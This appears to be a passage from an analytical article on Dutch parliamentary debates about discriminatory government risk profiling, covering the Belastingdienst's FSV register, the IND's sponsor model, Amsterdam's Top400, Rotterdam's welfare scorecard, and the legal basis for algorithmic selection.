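KPMG had earlier counted only 313 signals. Vijlbrief still cited that figure in June 2021, though he conceded that he could not rule out ethnic profiling. Six months later, PwC found about 13,000 people whose entries included sensitive data or nationality. The two figures are not directly comparable, since PwC also counted medical and criminal records and found passport scans among the attachments.

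### What "institutional racism" meant

On 30 May 2022 Van Rij wrote to the House that there had been institutional racism in parts of the Belastingdienst's work. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the Dutch government had never before acknowledged institutional racism anywhere. Van Rij relied on a definition by the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the national human rights institute. It defines racism as institutional when it is present in an organisation's practices and amounts to more than isolated incidents, whether or not anyone intended it. Van Rij concluded that manuals with instructions about ethnicity instead of tax were a form of institutional racism.

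Omtzigt said he did not understand how an organisation could be institutionally racist without anybody acting in a racist way. He said somebody had written the line about "-ić" and somebody had put the manual into use. Azarkan argued that only people discriminate, not institutions. The definition partly resolves this, because an instruction can single out a group whatever the official who follows it thinks, but it does not settle who is responsible.

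Van Rij said that the Belastingdienst knew who had written the manuals, but that management records did not show that anyone had submitted them for approval. He called this failed leadership. Alkaya objected that failure implies good intentions, and suggested that managers had approved the practice, openly or tacitly. Van Rij said he had no indication of that. He also insisted that the problem had arisen in a fairly small group and that the Belastingdienst as a whole was not institutionally racist. Omtzigt obtained a promise that the Belastingdienst would keep management minutes for at least ten years instead of five, so that people could reconstruct such decisions later.

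### Where the data went

The second Marijnissen motion also covered data sharing. The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) reports that officials had sent information from or about the FSV to other organisations in 300 e-mail disclosures, which named 510 people. The recipients reviewed what they had done with the information and reported no consequences for anyone.

This is only partly reassuring, because the recipients were checking their own conduct and the searches could not cover information that officials had passed on by telephone. The Belastingdienst therefore opened a contact point in June 2023 for people who suspected that it had shared their data. It received 506 reports, many about refused debt help or extra checks by other agencies. None led to a confirmed case of FSV sharing, though one revealed an unlawful disclosure unrelated to the register. People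 had to request their data from the other organisation themselves, because the law barred the Belastingdienst from asking on their behalf. The Belastingdienst acknowledged that it could not completely rule out other disclosures.

### Who received compensation

In September 2022 Van Rij outlined a scheme that based redress on what had happened to people, not just on whether they had been in the register. The Belastingdienst would re-examine deductions for gifts and health costs that it had refused 11,000 people between 2012 and 2019, and grant them where the refusal had been wrong. Once there was a legal basis for the payments, it would compensate people it had shut out of debt restructuring, then estimated at 5,000 to 14,000. People could also receive damages if the register had held especially sensitive data about them or if they had stayed in it far too long. The largest group, about 220,000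 people for whom the Belastingdienst knew of no consequences, would get an apology and could still claim damages if they proved harm.

Suzanne Kröger of GroenLinks asked how people could show that they were listed because of discrimination if they did not know why they were listed. Van Rij held to the requirement: "If you can't prove it, then it isn't there either." The requirement is hard to defend when the Belastingdienst itself could not trace much of what its staff had done with the register.

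The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) covers a debate on 25 May 2023, in which Van Baarle of DENK asked the state secretary to confirm that about 17,000 people would have a correction to their tax return reversed, that some 2,800 had wrongly missed out on debt restructuring, and that the government had reserved €135 million. He said that most of the 17,000 would receive about €375, and that 90% of those on the list would get only a letter. Leijten was not at the debate, and Alkaya again spoke for the SP. He described a man who had gone bankrupt and moved abroad, and who now had to prove that the register had harmed him, and a terminally ill woman who was still waiting for her file months after a court's deadline had passed.

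According to Kuipers and colleagues, nearly 900 people faced the most serious consequences, such as exclusion from debt restructuring. The financial effects on them were still not fully known in 2024.

### Risk selection or tax facts?

The September 2022 debate also covered how the Belastingdienst should choose whom to check in future. Folkert Idsinga of the VVD called what had happened terrible, but argued that with 12 million income tax returns a year, some risk selection remained necessary. Omtzigt, by then an independent member, answered that trained inspectors could check returns as they always had, using tax facts such as an unusually high deduction, without a secret list or a record of anyone's second nationality.

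Their positions were closer than this suggests. Picking out returns with high deductions is itself risk selection, and Idsinga agreed that the criteria had to be relevant to tax. He wanted officials to test them beforehand and be able to explain them afterwards. He accepted nationality as a criterion only where a tax rule depends on it, as with arrangements for temporary workers from abroad. Van Rij counted 63 such rules. Omtzigt's remaining objection was that the House could not check the risk profiles for discrimination while they were secret.

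Henk Nijboer of the Labour Party (PvdA) noted that random checks avoid discrimination, but he still wanted to look where the risks were greatest. Alkaya accepted extra scrutiny only if people's own behaviour gave cause for it. In the 2023 debate he added that a milder version of the FSV would still be wrong, and that the Belastingdienst should turn to white-collar crime and letterbox companies.

None of these positions fully settles the case of the mosque donations. A deduction for a gift is a tax fact, and its size may be a good reason to check it. But the recipient can reveal the donor's religion, so a rule that uses only tax facts can still single out a religious group. Meanwhile, the Belastingdienst was designing a temporary replacement for the FSV, and the AP had judged the replacement's safeguards inadequate. Van Rij said he preferred to hear that before the system went into use.

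## Leijten's criticism of other government algorithms

In 2022 and 2023, Alkaya spoke for the SP on the FSV, while Leijten was the party's speaker in the House's committee on digital affairs, which dealt with government algorithms in general. There she again faced Van Huffelen, who had answered her FSV questions in 2020 and was now state secretary for digitalisation. In debates and written questions, Leijten raised cases of algorithms used on young people in Amsterdam, people on social assistance in Rotterdam and companies that sponsor migrants.

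### The immigration service's sponsors

The Immigratie- en Naturalisatiedienst (IND), the Dutch immigration service, recognises certain organisations as sponsors, such as companies that bring in highly skilled migrants. After recognising a company, the IND used a risk model to estimate how likely it was to break the rules, and used the score in deciding where to carry out checks. It also recorded the directors' countries of birth, which it called the composition of the company's board.

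The newspaper NRC and the investigative programme Argos reported this in May 2022. Within days, Leijten and her SP colleague Jasper van Dijk submitted 13 questions, which appear with the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Leijten en Jasper van Dijk* (2022). State Secretary Eric van der Burg admitted that the indicator rested on the false assumption that people in some parts of the world view legal rules differently and that directors born there would be quicker to break them. The IND's lawyers had advised it in 2017 to stop using the model and had specifically discussed this indicator. The IND stopped using the model in May 2021 without announcing it.

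Van der Burg replied that the indicator had never been part of the algorithm. He said that staff had recorded it but not used it, and that the IND had not refused any application because of the model. If that is right, no company faced a check because of where its directors were born. But according to the same answers, the model's score helped determine where the IND carried out checks, and it was among the data the IND gathered when choosing companies for joint inspections with the Labour Inspectorate. Van der Burg also said the four-year delay arose because there had been little urgency, since nobody worked with the indicator, but this does not explain why staff went on recording it.

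Leijten and Van Dijk also asked for a complete list of the places where the government used risk profiling, and asked why it profiled districts such as Feijenoord and IJsselmonde in Rotterdam but not richer ones. Van der Burg replied that there was no complete list. When they asked for the scientific analysis behind data-driven supervision, he listed legal requirements and assessment tools, but no study showing that profiles find more violations than other methods. He rejected a pause in profiling that would last until the government had shown it to be sound and proportionate. He wrote that profiles were standard in all forms of supervision, that staff were scarce, and that stopping everything could cause serious disruption. But he accepted that origin could count only for very weighty reasons, and never as the sole or decisive criterion.

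### Amsterdam's Top400

The Top400 is a list of young people in Amsterdam who the city fears will turn to serious crime. Leijten raised it in a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 15 February 2023. She said that systems listed children who were not criminals as potential criminals, and that the authorities then treated them accordingly on the street. She asked whether predicting which children would turn to crime was a good idea, what safeguards Van Huffelen wanted and who would monitor the practice. Leijten was furious about earlier written answers, from which she concluded that the practice was simply continuing.

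Van Huffelen replied that Amsterdam had used the algorithm in July 2016 and not since, and she agreed with the mayor that the city should no longer use it. Her reply contradicts Leijten's claim that the algorithm was still being used to decide which children counted as future criminals. But it answers only part of Leijten's complaint, because ending the use of the algorithm does not remove children already on the list. Van Huffelen did not say what had happened to the children selected in 2016.

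Leijten also argued that the police could do almost anything under the Police Data Act, because the GDPR did not apply and the AP did not supervise it. She was right that the GDPR did not apply, but the Police Data Act has its own requirements, including proportionality. Van Huffelen said the AP could always look into police algorithms, even those the public could not see.

### Rotterdam's welfare scorecard

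In the plenary follow-up to that debate, printed as the Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid*, Leijten discussed an algorithm that Rotterdam had used to look for fraud among people on social assistance. She said that a single woman on social assistance who also had another nationality scored high on the "scorecard" and was therefore a fraudster.

The last step is an exaggeration, since a high score is a reason to check someone, not a finding of fraud. Leijten also did not say how much each characteristic added to the score. Still, it is hard to defend all of them as grounds for suspicion. Whether someone lives alone at least affects how much social assistance they receive, but their sex does not. Using nationality required an exceptional justification by the standard Van der Burg had set out the year before.

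Leijten asked Van Huffelen how it felt to keep learning of such systems from the media. Van Huffelen did not answer the question and moved on to the motions and a letter that she still owed the House. The government generally held that municipalities were responsible for using algorithms properly. Kauthar Bouchallikh of GroenLinks had criticised this position as far too noncommittal in a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 22 March 2022. In the same speech, she had praised Amsterdam and Rotterdam for already having algorithm registers. Two of Leijten's three cases came from these cities, which were ahead of the national government on transparency.

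Jesse Six Dijkstra of NSC, the party Omtzigt founded in 2023, brought up Rotterdam again in a debate on 17 April 2024, according to the record published by the Tweede Kamer. He listed it with the Belastingdienst, the UWV and the student finance agency DUO as bodies whose anti-fraud algorithms had been unlawful or had plainly discriminated. In his view, the trouble was often that those responsible had ignored every warning. The IND's treatment of its lawyers' advice is an example.

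### "No, unless"

In March 2022, Leijten called on the government to stop profiling and to stop making and using algorithms until it had cleaned up its contaminated data and until ministries, agencies and municipalities had learned to work with a human rights test. She thought officials were already looking for ways around the new limits. She said there was a proposal to replace personal characteristics with holiday destinations, starting with Suriname and Morocco. Many Dutch people have family in those countries, so such a rule would still largely select by origin without mentioning it.

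The following week, she made a narrower demand in a House motion with Kathmann, Van Baarle, Bouchallikh and the independent member Van Haga. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Digitale overheid, datagebruik en algoritmen, digitale identiteit*, they asked the government to stop risk profiling "without specific suspicion" until it had finished the clean-up and carried out the human rights test. Van Huffelen advised against this, calling it too big a step. She could not fully guarantee that unlawful profiling had ended everywhere, because the ministries were still investigating, but she insisted that a human had to intervene after a profile flagged someone.

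Leijten answered that the principle should no longer be "yes, provided that" but "no, unless". Barbara Kathmann of the PvdA took this up as a compromise that would still allow profiling where there were good grounds for it. Van Huffelen found it too vague. She treated the motion as a ban on all risk profiling, although it was temporary and made an exception for specific suspicions. But that exception would have allowed very little profiling, since profiles are meant to find people who are not yet under specific suspicion.

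By the debate of February 2023, Leijten was more concerned with how parliament discussed government algorithms. She said that although the debate's title mentioned data ethics, members mostly talked about a register and a supervisor. In her view, it was unclear what had to go into the register, by when and under what penalty, and what the supervisor would do. Nobody had settled what the government should be allowed to use algorithms for. She said the government used whatever technology made possible, and people ended up in what she called a fish trap of profiling. She wanted neither surveillance by companies such as Facebook nor a state that watches people and puts them in boxes.

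She also said that in some situations nobody had convincingly shown that an algorithm led to better decisions than professionals would make without one, and that the government should then hold back. She accused Van Huffelen of refusing to stop algorithms even when it was uncertain whether they were any good, on the grounds that the government would otherwise come to a standstill.

### Would the government come to a standstill?

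Hawre Rahimi, a former IT entrepreneur, had replaced Queeny Rajkowski, who spoke for the VVD in 2022. He defended algorithms with the argument that Leijten rejected, saying that without them the government would need hundreds of thousands of civil servants to take the millions of decisions it makes every month. He added that speeding fines also come from an algorithm. Leijten asked where the VVD would and would not allow algorithms, and whether it mattered if the aim was to help people or to detect fraud. Rahimi said that he did not know, and that the government had to make its algorithms visible before anyone could judge them.

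Rahimi's staffing argument is convincing for the automation of fixed rules. A speed camera measures a car's speed and applies a limit, and it would be absurd to have an official do this by hand for every car. But a risk profile only changes which cases officials investigate. Without one, an agency could give the same staff cases chosen in other ways, such as at random. It might find less fraud for the same effort, which would be a real drawback, but it would not need hundreds of thousands of extra people. Van der Burg's argument about scarce staff is therefore better than Rahimi's, provided that the profile finds more violations than the alternatives. Leijten and Van Dijk had asked for evidence of this and not received it.

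Leijten's test also has problems. Professionals are not a neutral standard, as the Belastingdienst's instruction about surnames ending in "-ić" showed. She also did not say whether "better" meant more accurate, fairer or faster. A profile that finds more fraud may also burden one group of innocent people more than another, so an agency would have to decide how to weigh the two. To measure these effects, it needs to compare the profile's results with those of officials or random checks. The complete halt to making algorithms that she had demanded in March 2022 would make that comparison harder, whereas "no, unless" allows a trial.

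In the 2022 committee debate, Danai van Weerdenburg of the radical-right PVV had pointed out that an agency that no longer holds data on characteristics such as origin cannot check whether its algorithm disadvantages people with those characteristics. Stephan van Baarle of DENK replied that the purpose matters, and that using such data to promote equal representation differs from using them to pick out people on social assistance. The same distinction would allow an agency to keep data on origin for testing a model without using them in the score.

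The Christian Democrat Slootweg pointed out in 2023 that municipalities sometimes also use algorithms to find people who do not claim support they are entitled to. Van Huffelen gave help with debts as an example. Such a system also sorts people, but a mistake may lead to an unnecessary offer of help instead of an unjustified investigation. Leijten's question about service and fraud detection suggests that she saw this difference, though she did not make the distinction when she called for an end to profiling in 2022.

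Rahimi later moved closer to her position. He conceded in February that even a simple rule can become difficult, for instance when a man speeds because he is taking his pregnant wife to hospital. In the plenary debate, he said that at his own company he had always asked whether an IT system should exist at all and whether it helped anyone.

### A framework of values and an outside check

Leijten's main remedy was a "framework of values" in which the government would write down how it weighed convenience, predictive value and privacy against each other. Parliament could then change the order of priorities, and a supervisor could check whether agencies followed the framework. When Leijten accused Van Huffelen of refusing to carry out her motion on the framework, Van Huffelen replied that it was part of her work programme but would take more time. Van Huffelen planned to send a separate set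 of rules for government algorithms in June 2023. The first question in those rules would be whether an algorithm was needed.

The House also adopted a motion by Leijten and Don Ceder of the Christian party ChristenUnie, asking for more coherence between the various frameworks of values. This is a milder demand than a decision on which uses are acceptable. In April 2024, nine months after Leijten had left parliament, Six Dijkstra asked on behalf of his own party and the ChristenUnie what had been done with the motion. By then Van Huffelen had sent the House a long list of norms and measures for high-impact algorithms. Six Dijkstra feared that people would lose sight of the main aims among the bureaucratic details, and wondered whether a few principles and conscientious management would work better.

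A second remedy was to find out what already existed. In May 2022 the House adopted a motion asking for all the initiatives, pilots and laws that came out of the Ministerial Committee on tackling fraud, and the algorithms that resulted from them. Leijten linked this committee to large-scale data sharing within the government. Almost a year later Leijten had still received no answer. Van Huffelen said she would try to send a letter that week.

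Leijten had more success in pressing for an external review of the ministries' own search for discriminatory algorithms. She had asked for one in 2022 with Van Baarle and Kathmann, but Van Huffelen had called it premature. By February 2023 Van Huffelen had agreed to a review, but wanted the Auditdienst Rijk, the government's internal auditor, to carry it out. Leijten objected that the auditor also advised ministries on setting up their systems and might have to judge its own advice. She offered to propose an alternative with Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz of D66, with whom she was following the subject on the House's behalf. Van Huffelen agreed to take no further steps until they had made their proposal.

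### The register and its exemption

The algorithm register is a public list in which government bodies describe the algorithms they use. At the time of the February 2023 debate, it contained 109 algorithms. Fewer than 30 came from central government, although the ministries had reported 86 to the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office. Van Huffelen wanted central government's part to be complete by the end of 2023. In April 2024 the register contained 340 algorithms, mostly from municipalities, and registration was still voluntary.

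In motion 987, Leijten asked the government to end the register's exemption for law enforcement, because law enforcement algorithms can have far-reaching consequences and must not lead to discrimination. Van Huffelen advised against the motion because people could abuse transparency about some algorithms. She added that the government could still publish some information about them, but not every detail.

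This is a good reason for withholding a fraud model's exact indicators or cut-off scores, but a weaker one for exempting a whole field from the register, because the government could disclose in an entry that a model exists, what it is for and whether anyone has tested it. Van Baarle asked on what grounds the government would decide which details to publish, and whether it needed guidelines to avoid arbitrary choices. Van Huffelen promised to say more about this in her rules for government algorithms. The exemption was still in place in April 2024, when Hanneke van der Werf of D66 called it "not illogical" but also wanted a proper explanation of algorithms that influence important decisions.

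### A supervisor with teeth

The AP got a separate algorithms unit at the start of 2023. Slootweg suggested that it was more of an expertise centre than a supervisor, and Leijten adopted the phrase. She feared that the AP, which she considered underfunded, would keep getting new tasks and that the House would discover three years later that there was no real supervision. Kathmann had said in 2022 that the AP needed €100 million, while the government was offering €8 million extra.

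Van Huffelen objected that the AP could already investigate algorithms that process personal data and impose fines, as it had done with the Belastingdienst. She acknowledged that there was no legal basis yet for supervising algorithms more broadly. Leijten went too far when she said that the AP could not take an algorithm out of use, since the GDPR allows a data protection authority to ban the processing of personal data. But she had a point that a supervisor can have powers without the capacity to use them. She thought the Algemene Rekenkamer might be a more logical supervisor because it looked at how algorithms worked, but by her account it examined only about six a year.

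In motion 988, Leijten asked the government to equip the AP to supervise how algorithms work, how agencies use them and what they contain. Van Huffelen called this work very important but advised against this motion too, because she said the work was already happening. She said the AP had received money, would coordinate with other supervisors, and would remain under review to see whether it had enough resources. If the aim was already policy, this was an odd reason to reject the motion, since in the same debate she accepted a motion on access to data because it supported existing policy. The disagreement was probably about how much the AP should do itself and how much it should leave to other supervisors. According to a PVV member in April 2024, the AP's budget for coordinating algorithm supervision doubled that year.

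### Profiling without a specific law

After Leijten's departure, the debate shifted to whether agencies need a specific law for profiling. In the SCHUFA case, about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a preparatory step can in some circumstances count as a solely automated decision, which article 22 of the GDPR in principle forbids. Six Dijkstra told the House in 2024 that, after the ruling, the government's lawyer had concluded that opaque risk profiles that no law authorised were very probably illegal.

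The AP took a more permissive view in its advice of 10 October 2024, which the government summarises in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2025). The AP advised that an agency may select people automatically without a specific law if it uses the selection only to decide whether to act, for example by asking for information, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The AP attached five conditions to this.

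The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad* in April 2025. She argued that the five conditions do not help determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling, the subject of article 22. She also thought that the AP had overlooked the right to private life. Under the European Convention, the EU Charter and the Dutch constitution, the government needs a legal basis to interfere with that right, whether or not an official takes the final decision.

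Van Nispen of the SP put her objections to the government, which answered on 1 July 2025. On the first point, it said the conditions were meant for selections that fall outside article 22, so it was understandable that they did not match that article. On the second, it agreed that any interference needs a clear and foreseeable law, but said the law giving an agency its task also provides the basis for processing data. This second answer is weaker, because people cannot tell from a general task, such as paying benefits correctly, which characteristics may make them a target. SyRI had a specific law that listed the categories of data, and the court still found its safeguards inadequate.

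Much also depends on the official who reviews the selection. The government admitted that there was no definitive account of what makes human intervention meaningful. According to the AP, the official must understand how the selection works and check whether the assumption behind it holds in the case at hand. Collection staff who took a mark in the FSV as proof would not have met this demanding standard. But the standard protects people only after the system has selected them, so it does not answer Leijten's objection to the selection itself.

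The government agreed with Van Nispen that without transparency, people cannot find out what part such a selection played in a decision. It wanted all high-impact algorithms in the register, had asked every ministry for a registration plan before the summer of 2025, and was exploring whether agencies could always tell people when an automated selection had led to a decision about them. But it refused to publish all its profiling algorithms. The House had asked for a list of those that might be unlawful, and the government considered a list unnecessary now that the AP had said such selection was allowed under certain conditions. That reasoning holds only if the agencies meet the conditions, which a list would have helped the House to check.
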